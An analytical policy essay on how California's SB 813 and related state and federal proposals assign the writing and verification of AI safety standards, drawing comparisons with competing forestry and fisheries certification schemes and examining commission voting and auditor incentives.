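According to the same analysis, Fathom argued that comparable arrangements already work, citing FASB, the private board that writes US accounting standards; the cybersecurity frameworks of NIST, the federal standards institute; and LEED, a label for green buildings. Accounting firms, not FASB, apply FASB's standards, so it is a precedent for private bodies writing standards but not for the same body writing and verifying them. NIST is a government agency, so it is not a precedent for private authorship. LEED is the closest match, because a private council writes the requirements and an affiliated body awards the label. By January 2026, an IVO's certificate would also have been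 little more than a label, and TechNet now complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives".

In June 2026 McNerney amended the bill so that the state commission would write the standards, in two tiers. Minimum compliance standards would set out what a system needed to comply with state law. Advanced safety standards would identify systems that substantially exceeded that minimum, and IVOs would be the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standards. Independent experts could still have drafted advanced standards, but a public body, the commission, would have decided which to adopt. The commission would also have had to include criteria for judging whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate", given its purpose, the people it affected and how severe and likely the harm was. In June this duty covered only the advanced tier, and amendments in July extended it to both.

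The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, approved of having the commission set the standards and independent auditors apply them. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI, whereas established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's procedure for public comment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that working groups could draft individual standards and recommend them to the commission. That would have answered much of the Chamber's objection, since commissioners need less expertise to judge a specialist draft than to write one. The Chamber could still have objected to the commission's membership, although two of the seven seats were for AI businesses.

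The lists of registered opponents suggest that who wrote the standards mattered to the critics. In January, when IVOs still wrote the standards but the protection in court had been removed, the Senate's list still included the Consumer Attorneys and all three members of the coalition. In July, when the commission was the author, none of them was on the Assembly committee's list. TechNet and a regional business association opposed the bill outright, and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. This evidence is weak because the January analysis reused older material, including a cost estimate for designating MROs, and may have carried over letters from 2025.

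In a July statement to the Assembly committee, McNerney still promised "standards created by independent, third-party experts and academics", although the bill by then gave that job to a state commission. Within two months, further changes to the bill had made his statement more accurate.

### The amendments of August 2026

On 24 August, six days before the Senate's final vote, amendments removed the commission, both tiers of state standards and the criteria for an appropriate level of risk. The state's existing Government Operations Agency took over choosing IVOs. The bill had required working groups to help with the "development and revision" of standards, but now asked them to help with "identification", which implies that somebody else writes the standards.

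A further amendment in the same week changed what a covered audit, as defined in the bill, would examine. Under the 24 August text, an auditor would assess whether a model met the minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. In the final version, the auditor assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that compliance requires. An auditor can confirm that a company tests its models on schedule and records the results without deciding whether the models are safe enough. IVOs may still offer wider assessments of risk, but the law does not require them to check for any particular level of safety.

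The Senate accepted the changes by 37 votes to none. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) still opposed the bill. Its *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) argues that California was choosing auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what an auditor should check. OpenAI, which BSA lists as a member, supported the bill. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

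### The signed law

Under the law as signed, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an IVO. Each applicant must submit its qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable measures, whether it has expert staff, and whether it manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must publish its criteria, review them regularly and set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO.

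No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can hear about the audit and still find that the developer was careless, and the claimant does not start at a disadvantage, as they would have under the 2025 presumption. The wording covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result, so a claimant could presumably use a bad audit just as a developer could use a good one. Failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability. These terms are close to what the Consumer Attorneys asked for in 2025.

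AB 1405, a companion law by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Newsom signed on the same day, limits who may carry out audits. The Government Operations Agency must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct covered audits. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These standards govern auditors' conduct and don't determine how safe a model must be.

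Under the signed law, the IVO therefore writes the standards. It chooses the tests and pass marks, and the state approves the organisation based on its application. How closely the agency examines the methods will depend on criteria it has yet to write. The agency could reject applicants whose benchmarks are too easy, but the law does not require it to judge whether a benchmark is sound. BSA pointed out that an applicant does not need comparable experience, accreditation from a recognised body, or independent validation of its methods. McNerney's office, by contrast, counts ensuring "credible methodologies" among the law's achievements.

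Legislators will see little of what the IVOs write. The law does not require an IVO to publish its standards in full. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report that summarizes its standards and methods, but it may redact sensitive details. The first report is due no sooner than twelve months after designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, the Legislature will not receive a summary until 2029.

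An IVO under the signed law has about as much control over the content of its standard as an MRO had in March 2025, but the accountability objection is much weaker now. Under the first text, a private standard could have defeated an injured person's entire claim. The signed law leaves the claim intact and requires no one to pass a test, so the IVO's standard has little public force. California briefly tried having a public body write the standards, but it answered the objection mainly by removing their legal benefit.

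Legislators could still restore the benefit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects the two laws to be a first step towards more required audits. If legislators later made IVO audits compulsory, or a condition for selling to the state, the methods IVOs had written for voluntary customers would become binding rules without anyone having to reconsider who should write them. BSA adds that even without such a change, the state's designation can lend an IVO credibility with customers and courts. It also expects some companies to buy audits defensively, because a judge must treat them as relevant.

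### Identified standards

The clause on lawsuits covers only audits that followed "a standard identified under this chapter". Either side could still offer other audits as evidence under the ordinary rules. BSA objected that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard, by what criteria, or how a court should tell which one applies. BSA's letter predates the last amendments, but the signed text does not settle these questions either.

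The most natural reading is that the agency identifies standards after hearing from its working groups. These would probably be existing texts from bodies such as ISO or NIST, since the law requires the agency to consider such material and to align its criteria with established audit standards. However, the law explicitly requires the agency to publish "requirements or criteria" but does not explicitly require it to publish a list of standards. Alternatively, the working groups might identify standards themselves, and the agency would pass on their findings in its required report to the Legislature.

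An IVO might also argue that the agency identified the IVO's methods by accepting them when it designated the IVO. If a judge agreed, a developer could tell a jury that the state had identified its verifier's private standard. The law gives this argument some support by requiring the IVO to list its methods in its application, but weakens it by requiring the agency to state prominently that publishing its criteria does not amount to endorsing any AI system.

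Membership of the working groups matters on either of the first two readings. The law requires the groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It lists consumer, labour and civil-society organisations only among the parties whom the agency consults "as appropriate". The companies that complained in 2025 that the scheme shut them out are now guaranteed a place in choosing the standards, while consumer groups will have one only if the agency invites them.

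### Illinois and other states

Illinois has done the reverse of California by requiring audits without choosing the auditors. Its law, SB 315, applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Before the governor signed it, Duball and White's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* suggested that it might be the most stringent such statute in any state. Its definitions and enforcement closely follow the frontier laws of California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and the audit is the main addition. SB 315 was law by October 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

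In Illinois, two private parties, the developer and the auditor, share the writing of the standards. The developer writes the safety framework, which the law requires it to follow, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The auditor also needs a standard for the audit, but the "generally accepted" standards that the law refers to barely exist for AI. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute orders an audit from "a profession that does not exist".

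Every audit report must describe its methodology and the information reviewed, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read it. Officials could therefore notice if one auditor demanded much less than another, although the law gives them no standard of their own for judging either. The public gets a high-level summary from the developer.

A developer that needs an audit in Illinois could hire an organisation that California has designated, and the auditor could use the methods it described in its California application. A private method that California approved only indirectly could then become the working standard for a compulsory audit in another state. California's agency must also try to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere.

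Other states have gone less far. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027. In its 2026 letter against SB 813, TechNet cited an IVO proposal in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot programme in Connecticut (SB 5) to warn that each state would develop its own "best practices" and that some might be technically incompatible. The Transparency Coalition does not include Ohio or Connecticut among the three states it credits with laying the foundation for audits in 2026.

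### Proposals in Congress

The Great American AI Act would give federal officials more control over verifiers than California has. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for reactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a broad bill that also covers areas such as workforce training and international standards. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, write "standards of practice" for them and receive their results. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year.

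The Center would also write standards for developers, but these would be voluntary. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the binding parts are the Act's requirements and the judgement of the IVO, which must assess the "adequacy" of the developer's framework as well as the developer's compliance. An auditor in Illinois could correctly report that a developer had fully complied with the law while following a weak framework, but a federal IVO would have to judge whether the framework was good enough. Unless the Center's voluntary standards or its standards of practice settled that question, each IVO would have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, much as it would have under California's January text.

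Anthropic's proposal for federal law, also from June 2026, has the same feature. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, including whether it disagreed with the company's overall assessment of each catastrophic risk. Anthropic wants standards for evaluators to be developed and published, but in 2024 it wrote that working out what standards AI systems should meet would take years of trial. If so, evaluators would make many of these judgements before there were published standards to guide them.

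Trahan also has a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has not become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, reports that the revised text would set no binding federal safety standards. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Officials would have the last word on whether a model was too dangerous, but they could decide case by case, without a written standard that the public could read beforehand.

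## Rival certifiers in forestry and fisheries

Under California's signed law, several IVOs may write different tests for the same danger, and a developer may hire the one whose tests are easiest. Critics fear a race to the bottom, in which IVOs loosen their rules to win clients from one another. Forestry has had rival private standards since the 1990s, so its record can be checked for such a race. Fishing also has rival labels, but the dispute there has mostly been about how generously certifiers, as both industries call private verifiers, interpret the rules of one leading label.

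### The Forest Stewardship Council and its rivals

*Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) traces forest labels to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, where governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Environmental groups, including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund, turned to buyers instead. In 1993 they founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which writes rules for managing forests and lets producers who follow them put its label on wood and paper.

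Under the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) system, a forest manager hires one of several competing certifiers to audit the forest, and a separate accreditation body inspects the certifiers and can suspend them (Isman 2024, *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*).

FSC's members vote on its core rules. The highest authority is the General Assembly, which meets every three years. Each member belongs to an environmental, social or economic chamber, and FSC gives each chamber a third of the votes. Within a chamber, members from the global North and South hold equal shares, and within each of those halves organisations have 90 per cent of the vote and individuals 10 per cent. According to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* (2025), a motion passes if:

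- members holding more than half the voting power of each chamber take part, in person, online or by proxy
- a majority in every chamber votes for it
- two thirds of all votes, leaving out abstentions, are in favour

If the environmental and social chambers vote unanimously for a stricter limit on logging but 60 per cent of the economic chamber votes against it, the motion fails despite having 80 per cent of all the votes. A bare majority in every chamber is not enough either. If the economic chamber barely approves a motion, the other two must average about 75 per cent in favour. Timber companies can therefore block a stricter rule, but they cannot pass a looser one without support from many environmental and social members.

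In October 2025, FSC members met in Panama and voted on 36 motions, of which FSC (2025) lists 16 as passed. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) includes proposals to add a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples, and to strengthen oversight of auditors, but these are not on the list of passed motions. The motions' titles are public, but only members can read the full text.

The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) a year after FSC began, which gave companies more flexibility than FSC did. In 2005 a group of NGOs called SFI a "historic greenwashing effort" in a full-page newspaper advertisement. European forestry associations founded a second rival in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes, including SFI, that meet its benchmark. Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues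 explain in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (2025) that national governing bodies and international members, many of them close to the industry, hold the votes in PEFC's assembly. They report that by 2019 FSC covered more than 200 million hectares and PEFC 320 million.

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) runs a similar label for wild-caught fish. AFP (2013) reported that by December 2012, 183 fisheries had the label and another 109 were seeking it, and that together they accounted for just over 10 per cent of the reported global catch. The MSC's competitors include Friend of the Sea and a certification programme that Alaska's seafood marketing institute set up for the state's fisheries.

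### A model of competing labels

In *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), the economists Fischer and Lyon asked what happens when an industry label starts competing with a stricter one run by an environmental group. In their model, each producer chooses a level of environmental improvement, *s*. Buyers who know the level pay a premium *p*(*s*), which rises with *s*, but more and more slowly. Improving by *s* costs the producer *θs*, where *θ* is its cost per unit of improvement.

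Buyers cannot see how a producer behaves, so without a label no producer earns a premium or improves. If there is one label with standard *s*, a producer joins when the premium *p*(*s*) exceeds the cost *θs*. Tightening the standard makes the producers who stay improve more but drives away those close to the cutoff.

The environmental group sets its standard to maximize total improvement, which is the standard multiplied by the share of producers who meet it, while the industry body sets its standard to maximize producers' total profit. Fischer and Lyon prove that, for most common patterns of costs, the environmental group would set a stricter standard than the industry body if each were the only certifier.

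When both labels exist, a producer picks the more profitable one. The strict label attracts producers who can improve cheaply. The industry body then has less reason to set a demanding standard, because the producers who could most easily meet it have left. If its standard stays below its rival's, it is looser than the one it would have set alone.

Fischer and Lyon work through an example in which unit costs are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1 and the premium is the natural logarithm of 1 + *s*. The last column below shows the standards multiplied by their market shares.

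| Labels on offer | Standard | Premium | Share of producers | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict label alone | 9 | 2.303 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry label alone | 2.162 | 1.151 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both: strict label | 9 | 2.303 | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| Both: industry label | 1.529 | 0.928 | 42.3% | 0.65 |

The strict label keeps its standard at 9 but loses nearly half its producers. Apart from rounding, the two labels together achieve exactly what the strict one achieved alone. Three producers from this market show why:

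| Producer's unit cost | Profit with the strict label | Profit with the lenient label | Choice if only the strict label exists | Choice if both exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.70 | Strict | Strict |
| 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.59 | Strict | Lenient |
| 0.50 | −2.20 | 0.16 | None | Lenient |

When the lenient label arrives, the second producer cuts its improvement from 9 to about 1.5, and the third raises its improvement from zero to about 1.5. It takes almost five producers like the third to make up for one like the second, and this market has almost exactly five of the third kind for each of the second.

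In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, competition between labels tended to reduce total improvement when producers had similar costs, because both labels were competing for the same firms. It helped most when a few producers could improve cheaply and the rest could not. Sometimes the environmental group loosened its standard to win producers back, and whenever it did, total improvement fell.

A second label always raised the industry's profits. An industry body that creates a lenient label therefore has no reason to want the strict one to disappear, since low-cost producers can still earn the higher premium with the strict label.

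### What buyers have to know

Fischer and Lyon assume that buyers know exactly what each label requires. If no buyer could tell a strict label from a lenient one, both would earn the same premium. Every producer, including those who could meet the strict standard cheaply, would then choose the lenient one because it costs less to meet. Buyers who eventually noticed the difference would have no strict label left to switch to.

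The strict label can survive if enough buyers know how it differs from the lenient one. In the market above, suppose these informed buyers pay 2.303 for the strict label, the rest pay 0.928 for either label, and each producer sells to a random mix of the two groups. Meeting the strict standard costs the most efficient producer 0.75 more than meeting the lenient one, and it recovers this extra cost only if at least about 54 per cent of its buyers are informed. The producer with a unit cost of 0.15 needs about 82 per cent.

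A producer needs far fewer informed buyers if it can sell directly to them, for example to a retail chain that accepts only FSC wood. The chain's customers need not know anything about logging rules if its purchasing staff do, or if campaigners embarrass the chain when it buys from the weaker scheme. Recognising a logo is a poor substitute for knowing the rules. Isman cites a survey for FSC in which about half of consumers in 33 countries recognised its label and about a quarter would pay more for it, but this doesn't show that they knew how FSC's rules differ from PEFC's.

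Informed buyers have less influence when a certificate brings legal protection that courts must honour whichever verifier issued the certificate. If the January 2026 text of SB 813 had kept the presumption of reasonable care, a developer would have received the same protection from an IVO with a loose limit on risk as from one with a strict limit. Informed buyers could have offset this only by paying more for products with the stricter certificate.

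### Whether the written rules got weaker

*Governing through Markets* (2004), by Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom, compares how forest companies responded to FSC in British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. FSC more easily won over large companies that exported much of their output, because campaigners could pressure their foreign customers. It had more trouble where landowners already had strong associations that could organise an alternative.

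Researchers disagreed about how the competition affected the rules. The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that it had gradually strengthened them, because campaigners kept publishing comparisons that showed where the industry schemes fell short, and the schemes improved in response. Others thought that competition had weakened the rules or left a lasting gap between the industry schemes and their rivals.

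Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) found in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* that much of this disagreement came from measuring different things. They separated three kinds of stringency: how many issues a standard covers (scope), how many it regulates with mandatory requirements (prescriptiveness), and how demanding those requirements are (performance levels). They compared FSC's US standard with SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. Together the two schemes regulated about a third of commercially harvested timberland in the United States.

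The scope of the FSC and SFI standards barely changed. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC's did so faster, which widened the gap between them. FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost companies money, whereas many of SFI's may have benefited them. The standards often made very different demands on the same subject. On Indigenous peoples, for example, FSC required companies to obtain free, prior and informed consent, while SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights.

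This is good evidence against a simple race to the bottom in the written rules. It is weaker evidence that competition improved them, because nobody knows what SFI would have required if FSC had never existed, and the study begins 14 years after SFI did. Fischer and Lyon's model predicts that the industry's standard would have been stricter without a more demanding rival, and comparing two coexisting schemes cannot test that.

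Comparing AI standards by counting the topics they cover would also be misleading. Two IVOs could both list biological weapons among the dangers they assess, but one could require experts to attack the model while the other asked to see the developer's policy. A summary of each standard, such as the one California's law requires, might make the two standards look alike.

In 2014 FSC tightened its standard, requiring companies to preserve at least 80 per cent of the intact forest landscape, meaning large undisturbed forest, in their certified areas. Isman and co-authors found that in Russia, companies with such forest became less inclined than others to join FSC or stay in it. They found some signs that the rule helped to conserve intact forest where companies stayed, but no reduction in the loss of tree cover there. One of the motions passed in 2025 is titled "Moving beyond fixed thresholds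 to outcome-based conservation for Intact Forest Landscapes". A rule based on outcomes could be stricter or looser than a fixed percentage, depending on who measures the outcome.

### Leniency in the audit

Campaigners have long argued that competition among FSC's own certifiers does more damage than competition between labels. The World Rainforest Movement complained that logging companies hire their certifiers directly, so certifiers compete to show they are the most likely to award a certificate.

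Isman tested this with the audit reports that FSC publishes. The data cover forests that held an FSC certificate for at least a year between 2015 and 2019, with more than 6,000 yearly observations, mainly from the Americas and Asia. Isman also surveyed forest managers about the fees they paid. Since nobody observes the true number of violations, the results depend on a statistical model meant to account for the possibility that better-run forests choose certain certifiers.

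All the certifiers applied FSC's rules, but the most lenient reported only about a third as many violations as the strictest, other things being equal. Forest companies were willing to pay on average over $4,000 more, about 40 per cent of the average fee, for a certifier that reported one standard deviation fewer violations. When the accreditation body had inspected a certifier, the inspection was associated with roughly twice as many reported violations from that certifier.

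Isman then simulated suspending the most lenient certifier. Participation fell by almost 6 per cent, because some companies left FSC instead of switching to a stricter certifier, but overall compliance, counting both the forests that stayed and those that left, rose by 2.5 per cent. In the simulations, raising the minimum rigour of all certifiers kept improving overall compliance until the minimum had risen by about 250 per cent. Further increases lowered it, because departures reduced compliance by more than stricter audits improved it.

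This limit exists because FSC is voluntary. California's agency has the same problem, since developers don't have to hire an IVO and a strict designation policy could leave the IVOs without customers. Illinois avoids it by requiring large frontier developers to have an audit. A state that requires audits can insist on rigorous ones without driving away the auditors' clients, but it has to know what makes an audit rigorous.

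FSC has at least partly responded to the problem. In 2024, FSC and its accreditation body reviewed certification in China. The resulting guidance addresses auditors who hide conflicts of interest or behave unethically, according to FSC's *New public guidance from ASI on strengthening integrity in certification practices*.

Critics of the MSC make a similar charge. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) argues that certifiers who interpret the criteria leniently might expect more work and more profit from annual audits. Anyone could formally object to a certification, but this could cost up to £15,000 until August 2010 and up to £5,000 afterwards. A lawyer rather than a scientist decided the case.

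*A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) examined all 19 objections made in the label's first 15 years. According to WholeFoods Magazine, these covered 12 per cent of certified fisheries but 35 per cent of certified seafood by weight. Only one succeeded, against a mackerel fishery in the Faroe Islands. Christian and colleagues concluded that the MSC's principles were "too lenient and discretionary" and let certifiers interpret them too generously.

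According to AFP, the MSC replied that the study seemed to involve a conflict of interest, because about a third of the objections came from its own authors or their employers. It added that objections in nine cases had led to 13 extra conditions on the fisheries, and that it had refused nine other applicants without anyone objecting. These points are fair, and they make the success rate of one in 19 weaker evidence than it looks. The MSC also said the procedure was not meant to review a fishery against its standard, so an objector could be right about the fish and still lose. That left outsiders with no effective way to challenge a certifier's judgement about the fish.

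The effect of either kind of forest label is also uncertain. Dröge and colleagues compared certification with forest loss in more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant link between greater coverage and less forest loss. National averages can hide local effects, and about 85 per cent of certified forest is in Europe and North America, far from the tropical deforestation that inspired the labels. Local studies have had mixed results. One in Chile found that FSC certification reduced the conversion of natural forest to plantations by 13 per cent, while one in Sweden found that neither FSC nor PEFC reduced forest degradation. Comparing the written standards of two AI verifiers will likewise reveal little about which one prevents more harm.

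### AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents

AI already has a label of this kind. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records with little supervision. According to GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), the standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and societal risks, and testing involves thousands of simulated attacks.

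Accounts of who helped write AIUC-1 vary. Fieldguide (2026), a company with an AIUC-1 certificate, names the law firm Orrick, Stanford, MIT, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The chief executive of Schellman, an auditing firm, credits a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* counts more than 100 executives and says that companies including Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and UiPath gave technical advice. These are mostly companies that sell or buy AI agents. None of the lists includes a consumer group or a trade union, the kind of member that would sit in FSC's social chamber.

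AIUC also decides who may audit. Zeltser contrasts this with ISO 42001, whose auditors need accreditation from an outside body. By the time Sensiba received provisional approval, AIUC had accredited five other firms: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. UiPath, one of the technical advisers, chose Schellman to assess its agents, partly because of what Schellman calls the two firms' "long-standing relationship".

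Schellman describes a certification process in which AIUC's staff help the client fix gaps in its policies and systems, AIUC runs the technical tests, and the auditor then judges whether the evidence meets the standard. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice, but AIUC tests systems it has helped to fix.

Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), has criticised this kind of overlap in another setting. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai objects that the White House accord with AI companies requires independent assessments without defining independence, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. If an evaluator helped to design the controls it is reviewing, Desai writes, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny". Desai also praises a new joint service from AIUC and the American accountants' institute, which combines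 AIUC-1 with an existing type of security audit and retests agents every quarter. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the objection is sound and applies to AIUC too.

The auditors earn their fees, and AIUC has two sources of income. According to Mindgard, a security company, one business is built on the standard and its audits, and the other sells insurance priced according to the same standard. The insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict that FSC's certifiers lack. If certified agents keep failing, claims will rise, and whoever bears the losses will want a tougher standard. But AIUC also gains from issuing more certificates, since each certified company is a potential insurance customer. How it balances these incentives probably depends on how much of the losses it bears itself.

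In one essay, Isman uses game theory to examine when it helps to audit the auditors. Isman concludes that an accreditation body improves matters only if buyers are sophisticated or accreditation is compulsory, and that the body should not be a profit-maximising company. AIUC's buyers are mostly businesses with security staff, so they may well be sophisticated enough. But AIUC is a company, and accrediting more auditors helps it sell more certificates.

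### How far the precedent reaches

AIUC-1 mostly protects the people who pay for it. A bank that buys a certified agent wants to avoid leaked data and invented answers, and it would bear much of the cost of either. FSC had the harder job of persuading buyers to pay for benefits that mostly go to others, such as people living near the forest. It succeeded because it campaigned for years and many shoppers already cared about the cause.

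A standard for catastrophic risk from frontier models would be closer to FSC's position than to AIUC's. A bank buying an AI model has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. In Fischer and Lyon's economic model, if buyers won't pay extra for an improvement, no producer joins a label that requires it. Insurance would help little, because the policy limit caps the insurer's losses however many people die.

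The small number of frontier developers makes verifiers more likely to compete by being lenient. These developers are large, well-funded companies with similar technology, and if their safety costs are also similar, the model suggests that rival labels would do harm, though this is only a hint because the model assumes many small producers. A verifier of frontier AI would also have only a handful of clients, so losing one would matter more than it does to a forest certifier. The developers could also create an industry label faster than American paper companies did, and three of them are reportedly already planning a standards body.

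Campaigners can pressure a few famous companies more easily than thousands of landowners, and FSC did best with large companies whose customers were exposed to public pressure. Governments, banks and hospitals buy a lot of AI and could refuse models that had only a lenient certificate, as some retailers did with wood, but they would need someone to tell them which certificates were lenient.

Outsiders could scrutinize forestry certification because the standards were public and because FSC, unlike its rivals, published its audit results. Isman discovered from those reports that some certifiers found three times as many violations as others. California's IVOs do not have to publish even their standards in full. If one IVO found a third as many problems as another, customers and campaigners would have no comparable set of reports to learn it from.

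## Who sits on the boards, and who pays them

Timber companies cannot loosen FSC's rules on their own, because environmental and social members hold two thirds of the votes. A common reply to the accountability objection is that AI standards could work in a similar way. Voters may have no control over a private standard, but a board drawn from the groups it affects could represent them. The 2025 text of SB 813 reflected this idea by calling verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organisations".

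A board seat gives a group a say in decisions, but it does not let the public remove other members, and a group that is always outvoted has little influence. How well board seats answer the legitimacy objection therefore depends on who appoints the members, how many votes a decision needs, and who pays for the work.

### The seven seats in SB 813

The commission in SB 813's July 2026 text would have been a public body, but legislators divided its seats by interest, as a private multistakeholder board would. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the text in its analysis:

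| Seat | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| A business that develops or uses AI, with more than 100 workers | The Governor |
| A business that develops or uses AI, with fewer than 100 workers | The Governor |
| A practising accountant with experience of auditing AI | The Governor |
| An academic who has researched AI safety | The Governor |
| A representative of civil society | The Speaker of the Assembly |
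| A representative of workers | The Senate Rules Committee |
| The Attorney General or a deputy | Voters, who elect the Attorney General |

The text set no voting rule, so assume that a standard needs four of the seven votes. Suppose the commission votes on a harder test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The two businesses oppose it because of the cost, and the civil-society member, the workers' representative and the Attorney General support it. The other two members decide:

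| Accountant | Academic | Votes for the harder test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 5 | Passes |
| For | Against | 4 | Passes |
| Against | For | 4 | Passes |
| Against | Against | 3 | Fails |

Supporters of the harder test need to win over only one of the accountant and the academic, so the businesses need both to block it. If those two each voted by coin toss, the test would be adopted three times in four.

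Real members would also trade votes across these lines. The two businesses need any two of the other five members, and there are ten such pairs. They might win over the workers' representative by supporting strict rules on software that monitors employees, and then they would need only the accountant's vote.

### An accountant who gains from audits

Accounting firms sell audits, and some in the profession already want the AI work. An opinion article in Accounting Today, *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, calls the current AI assurance market "pre-professional" by the accountants' own audit standard. Suppose the accountant on the commission always votes for whatever brings the profession more work, and the other members divide as before.

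| Proposal | Effect on accounting firms | Accountant's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the standard depend on a full audit of the developer's internal controls | More work | For | Passes, whatever the academic does |
| Let specialists who attack the model replace part of that audit | Less work | Against | The academic decides |
| Suspend auditors who sell advice to the companies they audit | Less work | Against | The academic decides |

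The commission would reliably vote for more auditing, but its votes on the quality of the audits would depend on one professor. A developer with a dangerous model can still pass a thorough audit of its controls, so the auditing profession's interest in more audits differs from the public's interest in safety.

The July amendments made this more likely. Under the June text, the seat belonged to the president of the California Board of Accountancy, which oversees the state's accountants, or to a deputy. The amendments gave it to a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession". They also redefined the minimum compliance standard partly in terms of internal controls, which accountants are used to auditing.

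### Appointment, removal and outside jobs

Encode, an advocacy group, had asked McNerney to let the Legislature fill a meaningful share of the seats, so that no single branch of government had undue influence. McNerney agreed to give the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. But the amendment that changed the accountant's seat also let the Governor fill it, so the Governor's share fell only from five seats to four. That is still a majority, and these are the same four members the businesses need in the example above.

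Voters would have some control because they elect the Governor, but members would serve fixed four-year terms, and the text gave no grounds for removing anyone early. Members could be reappointed, so a member who wanted a second term would have had a reason to please whoever made the appointment. A single longer term would weaken that pressure but make a bad member harder to replace.

The text did not bar members from keeping their other jobs. The business members would presumably have kept working for companies that the standards affected, and the accountant for a firm that might sell audits based on those standards. If a large developer's representative voted to raise the pass mark, their employer would bear the cost.

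The categories were also loose. A bank that uses AI could have filled the seat for larger businesses, and a bank may well want developers tested hard, because it suffers when a model leaks its customers' data. The civil-society seat was open to "public policy institutes", some of which take money from technology companies. Who is appointed can therefore matter more than how the seats are divided. The division was provisional too. If a separate bill on online safety had passed, that bill's commission would have taken over the work and the seven seats would have disappeared.

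### Votes needed, and members who do not turn up

A five-vote rule would guard against capture by either side, but it would also leave things as they are when the sides disagree. The harder test would need the votes of both the accountant and the academic, and if each decided by coin toss, its chance of passing would fall from three in four to one in four. The businesses could no longer pass a weak standard with just those two members' help. If there is no standard yet, a disagreement would leave it that way, which may suit developers well.

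A board could instead require four votes to tighten a standard and five to loosen it. The two businesses, the accountant and the academic could not then loosen a test without a vote from at least one of the other three members. Revisions would be difficult because a new version of a test is often harder in one respect and easier in another, and somebody would have to decide whether it tightened or loosened the standard.

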